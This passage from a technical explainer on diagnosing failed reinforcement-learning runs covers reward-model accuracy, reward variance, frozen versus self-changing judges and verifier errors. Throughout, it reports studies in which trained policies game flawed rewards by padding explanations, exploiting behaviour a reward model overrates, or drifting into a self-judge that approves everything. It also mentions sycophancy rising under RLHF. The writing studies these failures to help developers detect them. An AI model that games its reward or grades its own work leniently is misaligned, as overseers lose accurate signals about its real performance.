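| Reward is flat, and answers to the same prompt get nearly equal scores | The reward misses differences, or the answers are all alike | Score pairs in which one answer is clearly better |
| Reward is flat, although scores within a prompt vary | Small learning rate, high $\beta$ or a reward that doesn't reach the updates | Inspect the advantages, then compare the policy with best-of-4 |
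| The policy wins on the full objective, but people prefer best-of-n, which also has a higher reward | $\beta$ is too high | Train again with a lower $\beta$ |
| The policy beats best-of-n on training prompts and loses on new ones | Failure to generalise | Train on more varied prompts |
| The average proxy gap is close to zero | Opposite faults on different prompts | Count the cases prompt by prompt |
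| The verdict changes when the preferred answers come from the policy itself | Unfamiliar answers, or a self-judge that favours its own style | Substitute a similarly poor answer from another model |
| A self-judge's scores rise, but a saved earlier judge sees no improvement | The judge has become more lenient | Have both judges score the old and new answers |

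## Which controlled runs confirm the diagnosis?

Scores from a finished run can suggest whether the reward or the optimiser failed. To confirm the diagnosis, developers change only one component and train again. In the background section, a run with a tiny learning rate and a run with a flat reward both ended with an average true reward of 0.70. If developers repeat both runs with an exact reward, the one with the tiny learning rate still ends at 0.70, while the other reaches 1.35 (at $\beta = 1$), so only the flat-reward run had a reward problem.

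Leike and colleagues say one advantage of learning a reward separately from the policy is that developers can check each for faults on its own. Self-reward loses this separation because the same update changes both, but saved copies of the model restore much of it.

Swapping the reward can easily change something else by accident. If training has a KL penalty and the new reward's scores are ten times as spread out as the old one's, the swap also has the effect of dividing $\beta$ by ten. Developers can avoid this by rescaling the new reward so that both have the same spread on the starting policy's answers. The learning rate is harder to handle, because the best value for one reward may be poor for another. Tuning it equally hard for each reward can be fairer than using the same value throughout.

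### Replacing the reward with an exact one

Dash and colleagues, whose self-judging model collapsed into approving everything, also trained Command R7B with separate, fixed judges. Each judge worked through the same kind of checklist, so the reward could be wrong either because the checklist had the wrong questions or because the judge answered them wrongly. The team varied the checklist and the judge but kept the training prompts and the GRPO procedure the same, apart from choosing the best learning rate for each setting. These are the IFEval scores after 200 steps, from a starting score of 73.9 per cent.

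| Source of the checklist | Starting model as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| True requirements, from the dataset | – | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The team also trained the model with an exact reward, computed by a program that applies the dataset's own rules without a generated checklist or a judge. With this reward, the score reached 87.2 per cent.

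Training achieved nothing with the starting model as judge, but the same optimiser gained 13 points with exact rules, so the optimiser was not the problem. The gain can be split into three steps. Replacing the starting model with GPT-OSS-120B as judge adds 10.2 points, switching from DeepSeek-R1's checklists to the true requirements adds 2.6, and removing the judge's remaining mistakes adds 0.6. With GPT-OSS-20B as the replacement judge, the same steps add 8.6, 3.5 and 1.3 points. In both cases, replacing the poor judge adds far more than correcting the checklists.

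These losses depend on the rest of the setup. Moving from GPT-OSS-20B to GPT-OSS-120B adds 5.9 points with the starting model's checklists, 1.6 with DeepSeek-R1's and 0.7 with the true requirements. Two cells of the table are also empty. No run combines the starting model's judgements with the true requirements, so we can't tell how much the self-judge would have gained from better checklists alone. The smallest differences may be noise, because a score near 85 per cent on IFEval's 541 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

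A high error rate in the judge is not enough to explain a bad run. On the starting model's answers, GPT-OSS-20B approved about 28 per cent of the requirements that an answer had failed and rejected about 13 per cent of those it had met. Yet with the true requirements as its checklist, it came within 1.3 points of the exact rules.

Dash and colleagues also asked the judge for one verdict on the whole answer instead of one for each requirement. With GPT-OSS-20B, the score after 500 steps was 80.8 per cent instead of 84.2, but the change made little difference with GPT-OSS-120B (85.0 against 85.6). With the exact rules, the score had reached 88.9 per cent by then, so longer training had not closed the gap.

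The exact rules check the same 25 kinds of instruction as IFEval, such as length limits and required words. So we can't learn from the comparison whether the answers were interesting or well written, or whether the starting model would be a better judge of those qualities. Most tasks people care about have no exact reward, so developers have to run this test on the part of their prompts that a program can check.

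If the model fails to improve even with an exact reward, the original reward probably wasn't the only problem, but the update rule isn't necessarily faulty. The model may never write a correct answer, in which case every reward is zero and GRPO has nothing to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide to failed training runs, lists three things to check first when the reward stays at zero: the spread of rewards within a group of answers, the code that extracts each answer, and the reward for correct formatting.

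### Training a new policy on a frozen reward

Developers can also keep the reward and replace the policy. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine Atari games without showing them the score. The agents learned from expert play and from a reward model, which learned from comparisons between clips less than two seconds long and kept training on new comparisons as the agents improved. In most of the experiments, a program made these comparisons using the hidden game score, so the team knew the true reward.

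They then took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained an agent on it from scratch. These agents did not do significantly better on any game, although a finished reward model should make learning easier, and they did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the plotted runs for these three games, the reward model's score rose dramatically while the game score fell.

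The new agents were very good at raising the learned score, which rules out a failure to optimise. They had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. The original agents had avoided this because such behaviour was marked as bad in fresh comparisons once it became common. The agents were small game-playing networks, so the experiment matters today mainly as an early demonstration of the method.

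Ibarz and colleagues also used controlled runs to find out why agents trained on people's comparisons sometimes did worse than agents trained on the program's. People might have made mistakes, or they might have wanted something other than a high score. The team tested the effect of mistakes by adding deliberate errors to the program's labels, and performance on Montezuma's Revenge was very sensitive to them. But people had also penalised the character's death, which the game score doesn't, so both explanations were partly right.

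A reward can fail this test even if it worked well for its original policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained 50 new policies for each setting they tested on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When the original policy trained for longer between rounds of labelling, it performed better, but new policies trained on its reward model performed worse. The team suspects that nearly all the labelled examples in those runs showed good running, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements a new policy starts with.

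A failed retraining run therefore shows that the reward is unreliable from that starting point, but it doesn't prove that the reward spoiled the original run. Language model developers can make the test more relevant by starting the new policy from the original reference policy, training for the same number of steps, and changing only the random seed. The reference policy's answers are usually more like the reward model's training data. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that retraining policies on corrected rewards worked well overall. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, however, results got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the reward's repair.

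Developers can use the same test to check the last judge in a self-reward loop. They freeze that judge, train a fresh copy of the starting model on its scores, and have someone else grade the answers. If the judge's scores rise while the outside grades fall, the judge is no longer usable. Repeating the test with judges saved from earlier rounds would show roughly when the judge became unusable, but each repetition requires another training run.

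### Freezing the judge in a self-reward loop

A self-rewarding model can decline because its grades were bad from the start or because its judge got worse during training. Zhu and colleagues separated these causes by running the loop with and without a frozen judge. Their main measure is self-reward fidelity, which is how closely the model's grades match an oracle's on the model's own current answers:

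$$\mathrm{SRF}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y)|\,\big]$$

Here $o$ is the oracle's grade and $r_\theta$ is the model's own, both between 0 and 1. When the only verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe", fidelity is the rate at which the model agrees with the oracle. For Llama-3.1-8B, this rate began at 84.8 per cent.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee a useful reward. At the start, a judge that called all of this model's answers safe would have had a fidelity of 89.9 per cent, higher than the real judge's, without telling any two answers apart. Developers also need to check how often the judge rejects bad answers.

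To find out how much fidelity the loop needs, the team flipped each correct verdict in the model's first-round grades with a fixed probability. Flipping 5 per cent of the correct verdicts lowers fidelity from 84.8 to 80.6 per cent. For each flip probability, the team ran two versions with the same starting model, first-round answers, corrupted grades and first update. In later rounds, the current model judged the answers in one version, as in Yuan's loop, while a frozen copy of the starting model judged them in the other. In both versions, the policy kept training and writing new answers, and the team flipped no more verdicts.

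The table shows changes in the share of safe answers, in percentage points. The second column covers all three rounds of the ordinary loop, and the last two cover only changes after the shared first update.

| Fidelity of the first-round grades | Ordinary loop, all three rounds | After the first update, changing judge | After the first update, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +0.3 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0 |
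| 76.3% | −6.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

The ordinary loop gained 2.3 points when no verdicts were flipped. The gain almost disappeared at a fidelity of 80.6 per cent and became a large loss at 72.1 per cent. Correcting some of the judge's wrong verdicts raised the share of safe answers to 95.6 per cent. The optimiser could therefore make good use of more accurate verdicts.

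The first update lowered the share of safe answers by only about half a point, to 72.1 per cent. The share then fell another 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one. So the wrong grades did little damage directly, and nearly all the later decline depended on letting the judge change. This fits the team's gradient account, in which bad updates to the model's answers also damage the judge, but it doesn't show exactly what changed inside the model.

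Freezing the judge helps less when most of the grades are wrong. At 17.0 per cent fidelity, the model lost about 29 points in the first update and never recovered them with the frozen judge. Losses after the first update don't rise steadily as fidelity falls. The model with the changing judge lost 9.2 points at 67.8 per cent, fewer than at 72.1 per cent. The results appear to come from single runs, so the exact point at which improvement turns to decline is uncertain.

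That point also varies between models and tasks, so a developer can't apply a safe threshold from one experiment to another. Llama-3.2-3B improved for a round or two when the team corrected enough verdicts to raise its fidelity to about 80 per cent, but it stopped improving between 74.6 and 77.4 per cent. On ARC, a set of science questions, Qwen-3-4B improved slightly from a starting fidelity of 78.5 per cent.

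In further experiments the team changed the prompts instead of the grades so that the judge would make more mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B again declined after the first round only if its judge could change. But with a frozen judge, on prompts selected for disagreement between the judge and the oracle, Qwen-2.5-7B's share of safe answers fell from 86.6 to 79.1 per cent in the first round and had reached only 79.4 per cent by the third. Its original judge was already unreliable on these prompts, and freezing it preserved the mistakes.

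Freezing the judge can also hold back a loop that is working well. On ordinary prompts, Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.5 per cent with a frozen judge and 92.2 per cent with a changing one. The difference is small, but it is a reason to freeze the judge first as a test, and to keep it frozen only if it was drifting.

If the model declines just as much with a frozen judge, either the original judge or the optimiser may be at fault. Training on the oracle's grades would show which. Before that run, developers can estimate fidelity from a small sample of labelled answers. Zhu and colleagues compared a healthy model with 91.1 per cent fidelity and a damaged one with 74.4 per cent. Samples of 32 labels gave average estimates of 90.5 and 73.3 per cent, with standard deviations of 3 to 4 points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse, but not to tell 80.6 from 76.3 per cent, the difference between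 holding steady and losing 6 points. With 256 labels, the standard deviations fell to between 1 and 2 points.

### Scoring every training answer twice

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training logs alone can't, in general, reveal reward errors. Two tasks can have the same model, prompts and checker, even though every answer the checker accepts is correct on one task and some accepted answers are wrong on the other. The checker returns the same rewards on both, so the answers, gradients and saved policies follow the same distribution. A monitor that uses only these records can't distinguish the two tasks without outside information about which answers are correct.

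In an extreme example, the team also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence, but the checker checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt included a hint that had the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. When the team checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2 per cent of answers were correct.

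If an exact checker exists, developers can run it on every training answer without letting it influence training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task built for this purpose. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool it wants to use and the user's role. A language model has to explain each decision by naming the features that settled it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can find every minimal set that settles a decision, meaning a set from which no feature can be dropped.

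The exact reward combines precision $P$, the share of the cited features that belong to at least one such set, with recall $R$, the share of a set that the explanation covers (taking whichever set it covers best):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The reward also includes small penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features determine a decision. If the model cites exactly those three, its $F_1$ is 1. If it cites eight features including those three, recall is still 1 but precision falls to 3/8, so $F_1$ is 0.55. A reward based only on whether the cited features are sufficient would give both explanations full marks.

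The team damaged the exact reward in seven ways, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each version for 150 steps, and recorded the exact score of every answer. All the runs began from the same fine-tuned model, which had a true reward of 0.73 on rules it hadn't trained on. The table gives one run for each of six rewards. A step has no signal when all the answers in a group get the same reward.

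| Reward used in training | Logged reward at the end | True reward on new rules | Steps with no signal | Features cited, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.84 | 11 | 5.3 to 3.9 |
| Cited features are sufficient | 1.00 | 0.67 | 68 | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Decision is right | 1.00 | 0.71 | 137 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Exact, but misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0 | 5.8 to 4.3 |
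| Exact, but with one rule missing | 0.62 | 0.88 | 16 | 5.0 to 3.3 |
| A language model reads which features are cited | 1.00 | 0.87 | 26 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

The logged reward is almost useless for comparing these runs. Three of them ended with a logged reward of 1.00, but their true rewards ranged from 0.67 to 0.87. The run with a missing rule had the highest true reward in the table, even though its logged reward ended at 0.62.

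Arunkumar and colleagues identify four patterns. Under the sufficiency reward, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The model already stated the decision correctly, so the reward for a correct decision reached its maximum almost at once and then gave the model almost nothing to learn from. Random misreadings weakened the signal without giving the model anything to exploit. The missing rule and the language model judge changed the scores but did no measurable harm, because better explanations still mostly scored higher than worse ones.

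The team predicted these patterns with a test that involves no training. They wrote explanations of known quality and measured the selection error, which is how often a reward prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. It was 0.50 for the decision reward, no better than guessing, and 0.21 for the sufficiency reward. They also recorded whether each reward tended to score answers too high or too low. For the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with exact training, they fitted

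$$\text{damage} \approx \beta_{\pm}\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error, $u$ is the share of steps that have a signal, and the constant $\beta_{\pm}$ is 1.81 for rewards that score too high and 0.77 for rewards that score too low. (It has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) With $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.6$, the predicted damage is 0.22 for a generous reward and 0.09 for a strict one. A generous reward does more harm because it can pay for bad behaviour that the model is able to learn, while a strict one mostly wastes the signal from good answers.

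The constants are unreliable. The team repeated the work with different training software, a second model and several other changes. The sufficiency reward did some damage in all ten repetitions, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. But the damage ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The new constants were 0.57 and 0.18, which would cut the two predictions above to 0.07 and 0.02. Generous rewards still did more damage than strict ones, so the direction of a reward's errors seems to be a better guide to damage than any exact forecast.

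A failed run may not have a single cause. With 15 per cent misreadings, the true reward ended at 0.68 with gradient clipping, a standard limit on the size of updates, and at 0.08 in an earlier version without it. Either more accurate rewards or a more stable optimiser might have prevented that collapse, so a developer who tried only one would probably blame only the part they had fixed. A software fault is also possible. The team found that one off-the-shelf GRPO library was silently saving models that training had not changed.

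An exact score can still hide a problem when it averages good and bad qualities. The team tested their models on real access policies of a kind they hadn't trained on. The model with padded explanations had the highest $F_1$, 0.78, because it cited nearly every feature and so missed little, but its precision was tied for the lowest. Plotting precision and recall separately reveals the padding.

This experiment used models of about 4 billion parameters and one narrow kind of task, and none of the models judged itself. The harmless language model judge appeared in only one run. In self-reward the judge changes too, so developers would also need the answers-by-judges table.

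### Which test should come first?

Most of the useful information costs much less than a full training run. When compute is limited, this is a sensible order:

1. Label 100 to 250 of the current policy's own answers. Measure how often the judge is right, how often it prefers the worse answer, and whether its mistakes are mostly generous or strict.
2. Train for a few steps and count the prompts on which every answer gets the same reward.
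3. Add an exact checker to the logs of the next planned run, on whatever prompts it can handle. This requires no extra training.
4. Train briefly with the exact reward on those prompts.
5. In a self-reward loop, go back to the model saved after the first round and continue from there with a frozen judge.
6. Train a new policy from the original starting point on the frozen final reward.

The exact-reward run comes before the other training runs because they are hard to interpret if the optimiser can't learn from a correct reward. The frozen-judge run should come first only if a saved early judge's scores don't improve while the current judge's scores keep rising, because the judge is then already the most likely cause. The last test is expensive and mostly matters to developers who want to reuse the reward.

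These runs can be small. Arunkumar and colleagues completed their first set of experiments on one laptop in about 30 hours. Their two runs with the exact reward differed only in the random seed, yet ended at 0.84 and 0.91. Runs that show an effect smaller than 0.07 therefore need to be repeated with a second seed before they can settle the diagnosis.

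## Can an accurate reward model still train a bad policy?

Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so developers usually test the reward model first. They give it pairs of answers it did not train on, where the better answer is already known, and count how often it scores that answer higher. A reward model that does badly on this test is unlikely to be much use. But two reward models with the same accuracy can produce very different policies, and even with a perfectly accurate one, a policy can improve so slowly that the optimiser seems broken.

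### What do accuracy benchmarks measure?

*RewardBench* (2024) turned this test into a public ranking, using pairs of answers on chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made it harder. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model gets credit only if it scores the right answer highest, so guessing gives 25 per cent instead of 50. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. The model with the best average, 84.1 per cent, scored only 66.3 per cent on precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

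In Ties, one of the six domains, a prompt can have several right answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns more credit if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. In the other five domains, only the order of the scores counts, so a right answer that beats the wrong ones by 0.01 earns as much credit as one that beats them by 10.

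### What do the scores predict?

An early controlled test came from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on copies of the same preference data, after flipping a different share of the labels at random in each copy. Each reward model then took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies. This let them measure policy regret, the true reward that a policy loses by training on a proxy. They estimated it from the share of the possible gain that the policy kept:

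$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies were trained on the proxy and on the true reward with identical settings. If training on the true reward raises $J$ from 1.0 to 3.0, and training on the proxy raises it to 2.2, the proxy-trained policy achieves 60% of the gain.

The correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. The PPO correlation leaves about 60 per cent of the variation unexplained, and some policies did much worse than others even though their reward models were about equally accurate. Accuracy may predict performance even less well for real reward models, because their errors can be consistent biases that a policy can exploit, whereas random label errors are not.

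The most informative test pairs for PPO compared very good answers with middling ones, while those for best-of-n compared middling answers with poor ones. Wen's team suggests that PPO pushes the policy further, so its reward model needs to judge better answers accurately. Testing more answers to each prompt also improved the predictions, even with the same labelling budget.

Malik and colleagues found a bigger difference between best-of-n and training. They used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from one policy, and the quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores. They then trained the same policy with PPO on 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but decent ones, with scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all produced about equally good policies.

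Some of the highest-scoring reward models trained much worse policies than these. Malik and colleagues trace this to reward models that started from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompt. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the top reward model itself. A model that judges its own outputs has the same base model as the policy, which removes one cause of failure but doesn't make its judgements right.

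Other comparisons are less encouraging. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models at the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its own scores and PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternative benchmarks.

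### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A judge that writes out its reasoning can choose the better answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went badly. The judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but only because that reply has bullet points. A policy trained with this judge may learn to add bullet points instead of being kind.

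Lai's team trained Qwen3-8B separately with two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average test score kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. The team also had Gemini 3 Pro check the reasons behind each judge's correct choices on one benchmark. It rejected 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's reasons and 59 per cent of RRM-32B's.

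Across all the judges used for training, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policy. A stricter score, which counts a correct choice only if the reason is also sound, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. However, the collapsed run strongly affects this comparison. Without it, the published averages for the other six policies give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Checking the reasons still helps, but here it helped mainly by exposing one very bad judge.

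One of the six policies was trained with its own starting model as the judge. Its average score rose from 53.9 to 58.1, with most of the improvement in chat. Its scores fell slightly on programming and on two of the three mathematics and science tests, and rose by 0.1 points on the third.

Large differences in accuracy can still help predict which reward model will train the better policy. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts with a simple classifier that read the internal representations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On a fixed set of science answers, the classifier scored 0.84 for agreement with GPT-4o and the judge scored 0.61. The classifier also trained the better policy, whose rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the policy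 trained with the judge.

### Perfect ranking, slow training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain how a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be nearly useless for training. Their key quantity is reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among answers that the current policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

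Here $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. In the three-answer example from the background section, answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give a variance of 0.61. Another reward model that scores the answers 0, 0.01 and 0.02 is still perfectly accurate, but the variance falls to 0.000061.

A small variance makes the objective almost flat. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each answer, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The gradient for an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. For answer C, this is 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26 with the first reward model and 0.0026 with the second. With the same learning rate and no KL penalty, the second run moves in the same direction at a hundredth of the speed.

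The main theorem covers any language model that writes one token after another. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\geq\; C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and the network. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the proxy. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove this, because the gradient might grow quickly. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the policy can't speed up soon. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

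A second theorem covers the simpler kind of policy, which has one number per answer. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The inaccurate model gives one excellent answer a very high score and can rank all the others backwards. With 1,000 possible answers, it may order only 0.2 per cent of pairs correctly, but the policy quickly learns to give the excellent answer, as long as that answer wasn't too rare at the start.

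This makes it hard to say whether the optimiser or the reward is at fault. Every better answer scores higher, so the reward isn't defective in the sense used so far, and by Ng's test the optimiser is at fault. Yet changing the reward may be the best remedy. If all the scores are too close together, developers can multiply them by a constant. That won't help if the reward model uses most of its range on answers the policy never writes.

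For the same reason, the best reward model depends on the policy. A reward model that gives low scores to gibberish and nearly equal scores to all fluent answers would work well for training a policy that often writes gibberish, because the scores would vary a lot. For a fluent policy, they would hardly vary. Razin and colleagues prove that two reward models can each train a different group of starting policies quickly and the other group arbitrarily slowly.

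Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This may partly explain why accuracy benchmarks predict best-of-n results better than PPO results. Best-of-n can also help diagnose the problem. If people clearly prefer the reward model's best-of-16 choices to the starting policy's ordinary answers, but training on the same scores barely changes the policy, developers should check the spread of the scores before they replace the optimiser.

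### The experiments on reward variance

Razin's team trained Pythia-2.8B on several rewards, with the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy's own answers. They also made a flattened version of the true reward, which ranked all answers in the same order but with scores closer together. All the rewards had the same overall scale.

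| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the proxies raised it more than training on the true reward did. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

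After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, largely because of the flattened reward, which the team designed to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. The comparison included only a few reward models, so the exact correlations may not hold elsewhere.

The team then used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies. No single reward model was best for every policy. One had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but the true reward did not rise as much because the model was inaccurate.

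### When more variance does harm

Reward variance helps only if it comes from real differences in quality. When asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a model could correctly name Novak Djokovic or the doubles champion Robert Farah. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that one popular reward model gave Djokovic −1.3, Farah −19.3, and Jack Sock, who didn't win, −18.8. Much of the variance on this prompt would therefore train the policy to prefer one correct name to another.

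A reward model's accuracy can be split into two parts. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better answer scores higher. Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers get scores within a chosen margin of each other. A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and no specificity. Suppose wrong answers score 0, plain correct answers 1.0 and flowery correct answers 1.3. Every correct answer beats every wrong one, yet a policy that already answers correctly will learn to write flowery prose.

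GRPO can make this worse because it divides rewards by the standard deviation within each group. Four answers with scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 get the same advantages as four with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. This helps when correct scores are too close together, but it also magnifies meaningless differences.

The size of the spread still matters for pass-or-fail rewards. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that if rewards are +1 or −1 and training has no KL penalty, the size of the GRPO gradient for a prompt is at most $M\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group and $M$ limits how quickly probability ratios can change. With eight answers, $\sigma$ is 1 if four pass, 0.66 if one passes and 0 if none do.

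Viswanathan and colleagues estimate how uncertain each score is by running the reward model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. They then remove unhelpful variance by grouping answers whose scores are too close to separate reliably and giving each group one score. On tests of instruction-following and mathematics, policies trained on these grouped scores never did significantly worse than policies trained on the raw scores, and often did much better.

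### Success can hide a growing failure

Training may make one kind of failure more common even if the reward model is accurate overall and the policy succeeds more often. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *CRITICHACK* with simulated robots, where a program can record exactly what happened. They trained a robot to open the middle drawer of several, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images.

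Training raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but failures from opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Rewarding actual task completion instead raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a real robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent of trials after training on Robometer.

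Robometer had looked accurate because most failures were easy to spot. If we pick one success and one failure at random, the chance that Robometer scores the success higher is 0.85. This figure is an average over two kinds of failure:

$$0.85 \approx 0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91$$

About 17 per cent of the starting policy's failures involved the wrong drawer, and Robometer could barely distinguish these from successes. The policy made little progress in most of the other failures, which Robometer easily identified.

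Both outcomes became more common because both scored well above average. Optimisation with a KL penalty multiplies each outcome's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales, as shown in the background section. The rough calculation below uses $\beta = 1$ and assigns each attempt the average score for its kind.

| Outcome | Average score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 23% |
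| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 18% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 58% |

This can happen even if Robometer doesn't score the wrong drawer above the right one. Under weak optimisation, a kind of outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is higher than the average score of the outcomes it can replace. Luo's team notes that Shapira and colleagues had already identified the same condition for sycophancy to increase in RLHF.

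Developers can check this condition before training. They collect the starting policy's attempts, label each failure by kind, and compare the average scores. Luo and colleagues did this in nine studies, which included a second task, stacking blocks. The prediction was right in all nine, and in seven they made it before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A language model developer could do the same with, for example, confident errors and incoherent answers, but only for kinds of failure that someone has thought to label.

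The fix that worked was a change to the reward. Luo and colleagues re-rendered the images with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original position, then had Robometer score the new images. The robot therefore earned nothing for opening the wrong drawer. After training, successes had risen by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, which was again within the margin of error.

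Explanations padded with irrelevant features, like those in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, can become more common in the same hidden way even when the checker makes no mistakes. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), the total reward rose by 0.012 over 25 training steps, while the share of answers that cited exactly the right features fell from 58 to 33 per cent. The reward formula gave more weight to including every necessary feature than to leaving out unnecessary ones. A new formula penalised each extra feature, so padding no longer increased the reward.

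### Rare errors that a KL penalty can't contain

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from reward errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail if a few answers get enormous scores by mistake. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error. The result depends on whether the rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very high value shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

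$$\lim_{u \to \infty} e^{su}\,P(U > u) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed on the reference policy's answers and has a finite average. Then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a policy whose average proxy reward exceeds $M$ and whose KL divergence from the reference policy is below $\varepsilon$. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, its average approaches the reference policy's level as the KL divergence approaches zero. A policy can therefore get an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while being almost no better than the reference policy.

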